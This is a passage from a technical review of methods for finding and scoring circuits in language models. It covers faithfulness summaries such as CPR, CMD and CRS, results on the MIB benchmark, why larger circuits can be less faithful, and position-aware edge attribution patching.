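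*Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits that explain the answer to a single prompt, uses the same distance as CMD but applies it to each size separately. It clips the distance so that one very bad circuit can't dominate, and reverses it so that higher is better. The result is another curve, which shows how close the circuit is at each size.

### The benchmark's circuit track

MIB's circuit track has four tasks, including IOI. In the arithmetic task, the model adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits. In the multiple-choice task, the prompt states an object's colour and then asks for it, so the model has to handle the format but needs no outside knowledge. The fourth task, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), consists of grade-school science questions and has an easy and a hard version.

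The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). MIB only looks for a circuit when the model can do the task reasonably well, because otherwise there is little to explain. For instance, MIB tests only Llama on arithmetic. This leaves twelve model-task pairs, counting addition and subtraction separately.

Each task has a public test set and a private one, which the organisers use for an online leaderboard. The private IOI prompts contain names and objects that don't occur in the public ones. The multiple-choice task has only 50 private test prompts, so small differences there are weak evidence.

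Some methods rank nodes and others rank edges, so Mueller and colleagues needed a common measure of size. They count a node as all of its outgoing edges, and a single neuron as a corresponding fraction of them. Including a node therefore adds all of its outgoing edges to the circuit's measured size, even those not needed for the task.

The table shows the CMD of several methods on four of the pairs. All the methods ablate with counterfactual activations during the search, except information flow routes and the random ranking. Information flow routes keeps an edge if the output of one node resembles the input of the next, without intervening on the model.

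| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC easy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG's method applied to nodes | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | not run | 0.20 | not run |

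EAP-IG led overall on both CPR and CMD, but plain EAP was often as good on CMD. The node methods did badly, as expected given how MIB counts size. Information flow routes usually beat the random ranking, but not on IOI in the two largest models. The learned mask was more competitive on CMD than on CPR. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising, since its training rewards preserving the model's behaviour rather than finding helpful components.

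On IOI and arithmetic, EAP-IG's CMD was at most 0.04, which leaves hardly any room for improvement. On multiple choice and ARC, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.22.

A method can have a low CMD without ranking the right edges first. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do IOI with a circuit they had specified, and measured how reliably each method ranked that circuit's edges above all others. A perfect ranking scores 1. EAP-IG scored 0.71, and a variant that interpolates between activations instead of embeddings scored 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the random ranking's 0.44, although it had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02).

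The CPR and CMD published for a method may not belong to the same circuits. For IOI in Gemma-2, Arad and colleagues list EAP-IG with a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. But a CPR of 3.20 requires an overshoot area of at least 2.2, and the CMD for the same circuits would be at least that large. The two numbers must therefore come from circuits built in different ways, presumably by ranking edges by how much they help for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

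### Later results

The 2025 shared task brought modest gains over these baselines. In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and a learned mask initialized from EAP-IG's scores. For IOI, this raised the CPR from 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 small and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen. The CMD of their circuits was 0.04 or less.

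Nikankin and colleagues' circuits had a CMD of 0.02 or less on IOI in GPT-2 small, Qwen and Llama, but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where EAP-IG's had 0.14. A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. This worked well for IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but not in Qwen, where the CMD was 0.57.

Mondorf and colleagues report the best overall result on both summaries, but they submitted circuits for only three pairs of model and task. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner and conclude that the best method seems to depend on the summary.

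The gains became much larger in September 2026, at least on CPR. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tops the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method gives every edge a trainable score. At each training step it draws a random number *k*, keeps roughly the *k* highest-scoring edges, ablates the others, and adjusts all the scores to increase the logit difference. The cut-off is soft, so edges near it are only partly ablated. Because *k* varies, the method learns a single ranking for all circuit sizes. Older mask-learning methods need a separate training run for each level of sparsity, and Arora and colleagues estimate that covering all sizes this way takes about 50 times as much compute.

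A method whose circuits matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1. A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the model does. The same circuits would have a CMD of at least 4.6, far worse than a random ranking's 0.7. The leaderboard result is good evidence that the method finds components that promote the right answer, which is what its training rewards, but not that the circuits behave like the model.

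A direct comparison supports this. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared the node-level Matryoshka circuits released by Arora and colleagues with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, which scores components by ablating them in sets. Over the twelve pairs, the Matryoshka circuits had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. Their CMD averaged about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. EAP-IG's edge circuits in the original benchmark average about 0.06, so the node-level circuits from both newer methods are less close to the model than the 2025 baseline.

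### Giving small circuits more weight

Researchers look for circuits because they hope to explain a task with a small part of the model, but CPR and CMD mostly reflect large circuits. Arora and colleagues point out that a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25. Its faithfulness is near 0 up to half the edges and has to be 1 for the full model, and the area under the straight line between those two points is 0.25. Vaidyanathan and colleagues made the same objection in October 2026. On a linear axis, the range from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as the range from 50% to 51%, where nearly every ranking has already recovered the behaviour.

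They propose a circuit recognition score (CRS) that averages over the sizes on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{CRS} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, f(C_j)\}}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where the weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is the spacing between neighbouring sizes around size *j*, measured in logarithms. The idea comes from search engines and drug screening, where a good result near the top of a list is worth more than one further down. For MIB's ten sizes, the two kinds of axis distribute the weight as follows.

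| Circuit sizes | Share of weight in CPR and CMD | Share of weight in CRS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% (four sizes) | 1.4% | 39% |
| 2% to 10% (three sizes) | 14% | 30% |
| 20% to 100% (three sizes) | 85% | 30% |

With a linear axis, a method loses only 0.014 in CPR if its circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at the four smallest sizes. Many of the differences between good methods in the leaderboard's CMD table are no larger than that.

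Vaidyanathan and colleagues show the effect in two measured curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. In one, even the smallest circuits recover much of the behaviour. The other stays at 0 until the circuit includes about 1% of the components, then overshoots.

| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

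The late curve scores better on the first two partly because it overshoots, but also because it is slightly closer to 1 on average. By the formulas above, its overshoot area is about 0.03 and its shortfall about 0.02, while the early curve has a shortfall of 0.06. The late curve is closer only because the sizes at which it fails completely take up so little of a linear axis.

CRS counts any faithfulness above 1 as exactly 1, so it neither rewards nor penalizes circuits that overshoot. In the example with the step-shaped curves, A would have a perfect CRS of 1 and B about 0.82, although B is closer to the model. CRS therefore measures how early a method recovers the task, and it can't replace CMD as a measure of how well the circuits match the model.

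The results on MIB fit this. The Matryoshka circuits beat JuntaLearner on CRS for faithfulness because their average curve rises slightly faster. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that their own method did worse here, though they ran it only once per pair and without tuning. On their own fifteen combinations of model and task, several methods had similar average CRS, with 0.61 for a tuned JuntaLearner, 0.59 for ablating heads one at a time and 0.58 for Matryoshka attribution. They also apply CRS to tests that remove the circuit to see whether the model needs it and whether performance on other tasks suffers.

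Arora and colleagues suggest a different remedy, compactness. It also uses a logarithmic axis, but replaces faithfulness with the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one. Each prompt counts once however large the margin, so overshoot can't raise this share, but a tiny margin counts as much as the model's own. By this measure the Matryoshka method loses most of its lead. It is ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind, depending on the type of component, unless its training samples small values of *k* more often.

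### The smallest circuit above a threshold

A more common way to reduce a curve to one number is to choose a level of faithfulness and report the size of the smallest circuit that reaches it. The result is a number of edges, which is useful for comparing models as well as methods. *The Validation Gap* used a rule of this kind, adding edges until the score came within 1% of the full model's.

Elimadi used the rule to find out whether a model with simpler internal representations also has smaller circuits. Two copies of GPT-2 small received further training on the same billion tokens of text. One had ordinary training, while the other had adversarial training, in which an attack shifts the token embeddings so as to make prediction as hard as possible and the model learns to predict well anyway. Both copies could still do IOI, with an accuracy above 99%. Elimadi ranked the edges in each with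 EAP-IG and tested the circuits on 200 prompts. These are the numbers of edges at which each model first reached five thresholds:

| Model | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At the 70% threshold, the standard model has the smaller circuit. At 80% and 85%, the two models' circuits are equal in size, at least among the sizes tested, and at 95% the standard model needs eight times as many edges as the other. A comparison at only one of these thresholds could therefore find that either model has the smaller circuit, or that the two are equal.

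Elimadi argues that a subgraph below 85% doesn't reproduce the behaviour well enough to count as a circuit, so that only the right-hand part of the table concerns circuit size. On this reading, the adversarially trained model never needs more edges than the standard one. That is reasonable, but 85% is still a convention, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on where above it one looks. The faithfulness scores behind the table show why:

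| Edges | 128 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Adversarial training | −0.09 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model's curve is almost flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. When a threshold falls in a flat region, a tiny difference in faithfulness produces a large difference in circuit size. At 1,000 edges the two models are only 0.04 apart, but one is above 90% and the other isn't, so the table lists 1,000 edges for one and 4,000 for the other.

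The pattern holds across training runs. All six of the adversarially trained models that Elimadi tested reached 90% with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95% with 2,000. In a second pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, the model with standard training needed 8,000 edges to reach 95% and the adversarially trained one needed 2,000. These results all concern one task in one small model. On another task, Greater-Than, the adversarially trained model also needed fewer edges to reach 95% (2,000 against 8,000), but it was clearly worse at the task, so Elimadi doesn't use Greater-Than as a test.

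Replacing the threshold with the area under the curve doesn't settle which model has the simpler circuit either, because the order depends on the axis. On a logarithmic axis, the standard model has the larger area (0.87 against 0.60, where a curve at 1 throughout would have about 10.4). Both areas are small because the negative scores of the smallest circuits cancel most of the positive area. On a linear axis from 0 to 1, the other model has the larger area (about 0.96 against 0.94).

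The rule also works best for curves that stay above the threshold once they reach it. The adversarially trained model's circuit passes the 95% threshold with 2,000 edges, where its faithfulness is 0.97, but falls to 0.92 with 4,000. If the rule instead picked the smallest tested size from which the curve stays above 95%, the adversarially trained model would need 8,000 edges and the standard one would still need 16,000, so the eightfold advantage would shrink to twofold.

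## Why a larger circuit can be less faithful

In Elimadi's series, faithfulness drops from 0.97 to 0.92 as the circuit grows, so adding edges can take a circuit further from the model's behavior. This happens even though each added edge is a real part of the model and replaces some counterfactual input with the input the model actually uses, and even though a circuit with all the edges is the model itself.

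Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's. The outputs can nearly match because the effects of two missing parts cancel out. Adding only one of those parts then makes the match worse, even though fewer edges are missing.

### An additive example

Suppose a model has four components that contribute +4, −3, +2 and −1 to the logit difference. These contributions add up, so the full model's logit difference is 2. Ablating a component sets its contribution to 0. The table shows soft faithfulness as the circuit grows, for two ways of ranking the components.

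| Order of addition | 1 component | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By absolute size (+4, −3, +2, −1) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| By signed size (+4, +2, −1, −3) | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |

The curve moves above and below 1 with the first ranking. With the second, it rises until all the helpful components have been added, then falls back to 1.

The circuit's error is the sum of the contributions it lacks. If that sum is *R* and the next component contributes *c*, adding the component changes the error to *R* − *c*. The new error is closer to zero only if *c* has the same sign as *R* and is less than twice as large as *R*. In the second row, the contributions missing from the one-component circuit sum to 2 − 1 − 3 = −2. Adding the +2 component changes the sum to −4, which doubles the size of the error.

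In an additive model, the intuition is right if all the contributions are positive, because no single contribution can then exceed the missing sum, so every addition reduces the error. If some contributions are negative, ranking by signed size, which CPR rewards, always produces overshoot. If the helpful contributions sum to *P* and the harmful ones to −*N*, with *P* larger than *N*, the curve peaks at *P*/(*P* − *N*), here 6/2 = 3.

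More accurate scores don't remove the problem. Wu and colleagues propose a score based on conductance, which multiplies an activation's change on each stretch of the path between the two prompts by the slope there. They prove that in an additive model this score always ranks components by the absolute effect of ablating them, and that integrated gradients doesn't guarantee this. But the first row of the table uses a perfect ranking by absolute effect, and its curve still goes up and down.

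The two rankings also differ in real models. The average CRS of 0.59 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported for ablating heads one at a time used the signed ranking; the absolute ranking gave 0.50. The signed and absolute averages were 0.53 and 0.43 for EAP, and 0.48 and 0.44 for EAP-IG. Because CRS ignores overshoot, the signed ranking must have had less shortfall, especially in small circuits. This would be expected if the absolute ranking adds strong opposing heads early, as it does with the −3 component in the example.

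### Components that work against the answer

The negative name movers in the IOI circuit are the best-known opposing components. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports a larger group in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads. Each prompt lists sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. The metric is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the other.

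About ninety "reader" heads find the earlier sentences of the same class and copy their labels. Another 24 "brake" heads counteract them by lowering the logit of the most recent label. Mean-ablating 20 of the readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats. Mean-ablating the brakes nearly tripled the margin, raising it by 1.39 nats (95% interval 0.88 to 1.88), while ablating 24 random heads raised it by only 0.22 nats.

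A circuit that includes everything in the model except the brakes keeps 98% of the heads and has a soft faithfulness of nearly 3. Adding the remaining 2% lowers the score to 1, so large circuits can overshoot too.

A circuit that leaves out the brakes has a higher average margin but isn't a better version of the model, because its answers depend much more on the order of the examples than the full model's do. The readers attend more to recent examples, and the brakes offset this. Without the brakes, the model tends to predict the most recent label, regardless of the new sentence. Opposing components don't always help, though. In one gender-bias test, small circuits give the right answer where the full model doesn't.

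Gao and Gao also split the margin into the amounts that each component writes directly to the output, which is possible because the final residual stream is a sum. On prompts with twelve examples, the margin was 0.68 nats. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66, those in the nine layers before them 0.14, and the late MLPs −0.11. These contributions resemble the additive example, with one negative entry.

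However, such a breakdown doesn't reliably predict what ablation will do. From the direct contributions, Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven strongest heads in the last six layers would cause a drop of 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured drop was 0.16 nats, with an interval that included zero. They count this as weak support for the prediction. The effect could be smaller partly because later components react to the change. In another experiment, they replaced the outputs of two heads that encode the class of the new sentence with their outputs on a prompt whose last sentence belongs to the other class. This lowered the margin by 0.53 nats, but by 0.66 when they froze the late MLPs, so the MLPs had offset about a fifth of the change.

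Hanna and Mueller (2024) give an earlier example of overshoot in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They studied garden-path sentences, which at first suggest one structure but turn out to have another. When a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", it means that the politician signed the bill, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. The metric was the probability of the comma minus that of "was". The nodes were features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activations so that only a few features are active at a time.

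In Pythia-70m, their circuit for these sentences had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48. Their circuit for a second type of sentence ("The guitarist knew the song", followed by a full stop or "was") had 155 features but a faithfulness of only 0.20. Hanna and Mueller conclude that both circuits lack important features, and say that getting near 1 takes many hundreds of features in Pythia and over 1,000 in Gemma-2 2B. Adding the first circuit's missing features must therefore lower its score by more than two thirds, which means that, on balance, they counteract the features already in it.

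### Backups and self-repair

In the additive example, each component contributes the same amount whatever else the circuit contains, but the contributions of real components often depend on one another. Wang and colleagues found "backup name mover heads" in GPT-2 small that became active only after they had ablated the primary ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues, in which ablating one layer led later layers to compensate. That paper called this the Hydra effect, and the more general name is self-repair.

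Self-repair can make ablation scores rank components in the wrong order. Suppose a primary head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 1 normally but 3.5 when the primary is ablated. The full model's logit difference is 4. Ablating the primary lowers it only to 3.5, so the primary scores 0.5. Ablating the backup lowers it to 3, so the backup scores 1. The backup ranks first, although the primary contributes three quarters of the logit difference in the intact model.

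A circuit built from this ranking starts with the backup alone and has a soft faithfulness of 3.5/4 = 0.875. Adding the primary contributes 3 but reduces the backup's contribution by 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If the backup had overcompensated, contributing 5 on its own instead of 3.5, adding the primary would have lowered faithfulness from 1.25 to 1. A larger circuit can therefore have a lower logit difference even when both components push the output towards the right answer.

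In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small scored higher on IOI than the primary ones when scored by ablation alone (0.74 against 0.14), but lower when they also blocked compensation (0.60 against 1.16).

The method comes from the philosophy of causation. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break.

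The facts that one holds fixed are called witnesses. In a language model, they are components that come after the ones under test. The procedure first runs the model on the original prompt and records all the activations. It then gives the components under test, *M*, their activations from the counterfactual prompt, while it pins the witnesses, *W*, to their recorded values. All other components recompute as usual. The score is the resulting drop in the logit difference *Y*:

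$$\text{score}(M; W) = Y\big(a,\, M(a),\, W(a)\big) - Y\big(a,\, M(a'),\, W(a)\big),$$

where *a* is the original prompt and *a′* the counterfactual. In the example above, pinning the backup at 1 and ablating the primary leaves a logit difference of 1, so the primary now scores 3. The backup still scores 1.

Usually nobody knows in advance which components compensate, so the method averages over many random choices of *M* and *W*. A component that compensates for one head may also pass on the effect of another, and pinning it would block that effect. This may be why the backups' own score fell from 0.74 to 0.60.

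A better ranking of the IOI heads doesn't necessarily lead to more faithful circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a search method, JuntaLearner, on this idea, but pinning every eligible witness lowered the circuits' faithfulness scores in all three models. The drop was clear in Qwen3-1.7B (2.5 standard deviations of the estimate) but slight in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B (0.6 each). In Qwen, pinning did seem to make the circuits more specific to their task, in that removing them did less harm to other tasks relative to the target task. The default settings without witnesses did better on faithfulness and on the effect of removing the circuit.

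One explanation is that JuntaLearner also ablates components in sets. If a primary head and its backup are in the same set, the backup can't compensate, so their joint effect can be detected without a witness. Another is that the faithfulness test lets every component in the circuit compensate. A score computed with compensation blocked may describe the intact model better but predict less accurately what a small circuit can do by itself.

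### AND, OR and ADDER relations

The value of adding an edge depends on which edges are already in the circuit, and backups are one example of this. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways a component can combine its inputs. With an AND gate, the component affects the output only if all its inputs are intact. With an OR gate, one intact input is enough. With an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often linked paths with different functions that the task needs together.

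Whether a search finds an input depends on the direction of the intervention. The table shows this for two inputs, which contribute equally in an ADDER gate.

| Gate | Ablate one input on the original prompt | Restore one input on the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The whole effect disappears | Nothing returns |
| OR | Nothing changes | The whole effect returns |
| ADDER | Half the effect disappears | Half the effect returns |

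Ablating inputs one at a time finds the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but misses those of OR gates. Restoring them one at a time finds OR and ADDER inputs but misses AND inputs. Chen and colleagues run both searches and compare the results. Edges that only the first search finds belong to AND gates, edges that only the second finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches need to be equally strict, or the comparison will misclassify some ADDER edges as AND or OR edges.

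A faithful circuit needs every input of each AND and ADDER gate but only one input of each OR gate, so searching for the smallest faithful circuit tends to discard the other OR inputs, which serve as backups. A complete circuit, whose removal disables the task, needs every input of each OR and ADDER gate but only one input of each AND gate.

Suppose a model's output is the sum of an AND gate with inputs A and B and an OR gate with inputs C and D, and each gate contributes 1 when it is on. If A, B, C and D are added to the circuit in that order, faithfulness after each addition is 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. A has no effect until B is added, and D has no effect because C is already present.

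A method that scores edges in the intact model may also rank C and D last. Suppose the OR gate outputs the sum of its two inputs up to a maximum of 1, and both inputs are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The sum is 2, which is above the maximum, so the slope is zero and EAP gives both inputs a score of zero. Exact patching also scores both zero, because the output is still 1 when either input is ablated. The curve then stays at 0.5 until the circuit is large enough to include one of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that linear estimates like EAP's miss OR inputs. A search that deletes edges one after another keeps one of the inputs, because deleting the second after the first changes the output.

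EAP-IG should do better here. At two of its five points, the sum is still below the maximum and the slope is 1, so each input gets an absolute score of 0.4. The approximation is more useful in this case than exact patching of single edges.

AND gates, OR gates and sums of positive contributions can explain why a faithfulness curve stays flat or jumps, but not why it falls, because adding an intact input to any of them never lowers the output. A fall requires a component that either opposes the answer or suppresses another component, as the primary head does to its backup. Chen and colleagues state that any circuit breaks down into AND, OR and ADDER gates, which can be true only if some ADDER gates have negative inputs.

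### When a larger circuit is guaranteed to pass

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat faithfulness as a test that a circuit passes or fails. For example, a circuit might pass if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's output. They define the test as monotonic if, whenever a circuit passes, every larger circuit that contains it also passes. The intuition that adding components cannot make a circuit less faithful assumes this property.

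This is a weaker requirement than a steadily rising curve, because the score can vary within the tolerance. For example, the fall from 0.97 to 0.92 in Elimadi's series breaks monotonicity if the tolerance is 0.05 but not if it is 0.1.

Monotonicity also matters when searching for a circuit. Many methods start from the full model and remove a component whenever the rest still passes the test. Hadad and colleagues prove that if the test is monotonic, this ends with a circuit that contains no smaller passing circuit. Without monotonicity, the search can stop far too early. In one of their examples, a model takes an input *x* between 0 and 1 and sums the outputs of three units. The first two units each add *x* and the third subtracts it, so the model outputs *x*, which either of the first two units alone would reproduce. But removing any one unit from the full model changes the output to 0 or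 2*x*, so the search stops immediately and returns the full model.

Hadad and colleagues then prove that a stricter test is monotonic. It requires the circuit to stay within the tolerance for every input *z* in a set *Z*, and for every set of replacement activations α that the model could produce outside the circuit on inputs from a second set *Z′*:

$$\big\lVert f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \big\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in Z \text{ and all } \alpha \in H_{\bar{C}}(Z').$$

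Here *f<sub>G</sub>* is the full model's output, *f<sub>C</sub>* is the circuit's output, and *C̄* is everything outside the circuit. The proof requires *Z′* to contain all of *Z* and the activations to be freely mixable, meaning that any combination of activations from different inputs in *Z′* also occurs on some single input in *Z′*.

When a component joins the circuit, it takes its normal value on *z* instead of a replacement value. By the first condition, that normal value was already one of the possible replacements. By the second, the smaller circuit's worst error already covers that value in combination with every possible replacement for the other components. Every case that can arise for the larger circuit is therefore already included for the smaller one, so the larger circuit's worst error can't be greater.

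In the additive example, suppose each missing component can independently contribute either its normal amount or 0. The ordinary test sets all these contributions to 0, while the strict test looks for the worst combination.

| Circuit | Error in the ordinary test | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 2 | 4 |
| +4, +2 | 4 | 4 |
| +4, +2, −1 | 3 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |

In the ordinary test, the smallest circuit has an error of only 2, because the missing +2 offsets part of the missing −1 and −3. The strict test also includes the case where the +2 component keeps its normal contribution and only the other two drop to 0, which gives an error of 4. The worst error never rises as the circuit grows, because small circuits no longer pass just by having errors that cancel out.

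The usual ablation tests don't meet these conditions. They use one replacement for each prompt rather than every possible one, and they average over prompts, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Zero and mean activations may also fall outside the permitted replacements, which include only activations that real inputs produce.

The requirement that activations mix freely is even harder to meet. It can hold for components side by side in the same layer, as in the example, but it almost never holds across layers, because the activations in one layer normally determine those in the next. Layer 1 activations from one input and layer 2 activations from another can occur together on a single input only if layer 2 has the same activations on both. The proof also fixes the circuit's own components at their values in the full model. When researchers run a circuit, these components recompute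 their outputs from partly ablated input, so the proof's result doesn't carry over directly.

Hadad and colleagues tested their method on four small image networks with 8 to 72 components. They searched for circuits with zero or mean ablation, then checked these circuits against a continuous range of replacements. Depending on the network and the ablation, only 33% to 63% of the circuits passed. The circuits that their method had certified during the search all passed, and they were about the same size as the others.

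However, on the largest network the certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 components on average, so they simplified the network very little. Finding each one took about 90 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for the usual search. According to the paper, transformers are also still a major challenge for the verification software it relies on. For language models, we can only find out whether a larger circuit is more faithful by measuring its faithfulness.

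### Single prompts and averages

The curve for a single prompt can be much more erratic than the average curve for a task. Wu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness, the distance between normalised faithfulness and 1, on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. On one prompt, it was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 edges but about 80 for a larger circuit. They attribute such swings to testing the model on a single input.

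Single-prompt results differ from task averages partly because prompts with near-zero denominators have little effect on a ratio of means. Averaging also smooths out swings that differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the full model's logit difference is the same on two prompts and, as the circuit grows, faithfulness goes 2, 0.5, 1 on one and 0, 1.5, 1 on the other. The average is 1 at every size, although neither prompt has a flat curve. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of a component that opposes the right answer on most prompts, so a fall in the average curve is better evidence of systematic opposition than a fall on one prompt.

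To compare single prompts with less noise, Wu and colleagues define a pessimistic version of unfaithfulness. It is the worst value found at the given size or any larger one:

$$\bar{U}(m) = \max_{\hat{m} \ge m} U(\hat{m}),$$

where *U*(*m*) is the unfaithfulness of the circuit with *m* edges. By construction, this can never rise as the circuit grows. In practice, they take the maximum over the sizes they have tested. For Elimadi's adversarially trained model, the circuit with 2,000 edges has an unfaithfulness of 0.03, but its pessimistic value is 0.08 because of the circuit with 4,000 edges.

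The pessimistic value is a sensible correction if the smaller circuit scored well only because its errors cancelled out. But it also depends on edges outside that circuit. Suppose a small circuit matches the model well, but the next edges in the ranking add a component that strongly promotes the correct answer before adding the component that counteracts it. The small circuit then gets a bad score for a mismatch that occurs only in the larger one. Wu and colleagues recommend using the pessimistic version alongside the ordinary curve.

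## How the choice of token positions changes the circuit

In the additive example, the helpful and harmful contributions came from different components. They can also come from the same edge at different token positions. Most automatic methods can't separate the two because they produce non-positional circuits, which keep or drop each edge at all positions together. A positional circuit can include an edge at some positions and leave it out at others.

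Attention heads often act at one position in the prompt. In the IOI sentence, a name mover head acts at the final "to", where it attends to "Mary" and copies the name. A non-positional circuit that includes the edges into that head includes them at every position, including "When", "went" and "store".

Researchers who find circuits by hand usually record token positions, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Automatic methods could in principle do the same. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* described patching a single neuron at one position, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) gave each IOI head a position as well as a layer. But the original version of EAP, introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024), ignores positions. According to Haklay and colleagues, earlier automatic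 methods that distinguished positions had been tried only in narrow settings or on rigid templates, and a common workaround was to add up each edge's scores over all positions.

### What gets lost in the sum

Suppose edge A scores +100 at one position and −95 at another, while edge B scores +10 at each of four positions. Summing over positions gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 40, so B ranks above A even though A has a much larger effect at both of its positions. Haklay and colleagues call this cancellation.

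They call a second problem overestimation. Suppose edge C scores 30 at a single position and edge D scores 8 at each of 12 positions. D's scores sum to 96, so D ranks above C, although D's effect at each position is less than a third of C's.

To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI in two ways. One ranking summed each edge's scores over positions before taking the absolute value for each prompt, and the other took absolute values first. To measure overestimation, they compared the sum of the absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any one position. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the prompts. The table shows the share of top edges that changed.

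| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The top 1% of GPT-2 small's edges contains about 325 edges. Cancellation changes about 56 of them, while a new sample of prompts changes about 13. Cancellation also shifts the order of the top edges, with a rank correlation in the top 1% of 0.76, compared with 0.985 in the control.

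Whether these are errors depends on what the circuit is allowed to contain. The plain sum is the correct linear estimate of the effect of ablating an edge at every position, which is the only option for a non-positional circuit. Including A everywhere gains only 5, at least while everything else is intact, but a non-positional circuit can't include only A's helpful half. D matters more than C in total, and it is overrated only if each position counts separately toward the circuit's size, in which case D gains 8 per copy and C gains 30.

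The choice of positions affects how edges are ranked, but these measurements don't show that the resulting circuits are worse. More than four fifths of the top edges stay the same, and a faithfulness test is needed to measure how much the others matter.

### Edges between positions

Haklay and colleagues extend EAP to positional circuits with position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP). For an edge between two components at the same position, PEAP uses the EAP formula but doesn't add up the results across positions. A positional circuit also needs edges that carry information from one position to another, which happens only inside attention heads.

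PEAP therefore gives every head a separate node at each position. It connects each position *t′* to every position *t* that can attend to it, including *t′* itself. Each pair gets three edges per head, one each for the value, key and query.

The EAP formula doesn't apply to these edges, because it relies on a node's input being a plain sum. A head combines positions in a more complicated way. If *q*, *k* and *v* are its query, key and value vectors, its output at position *t* is

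$$z_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad (a_{t1}, \dots, a_{tt}) = \mathrm{softmax}(s_{t1}, \dots, s_{tt}), \qquad s_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Here *s<sub>tj</sub>* measures how well the query at *t* matches the key at *j*, and *d* is the length of these vectors. The softmax function turns the matches into positive attention weights *a<sub>tj</sub>* that add up to 1, so changing a single match changes all the weights. The matrix *W<sub>O</sub>* writes the weighted values into the residual stream.

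PEAP deals with this by recomputing the head's output with one ingredient taken from the counterfactual prompt:

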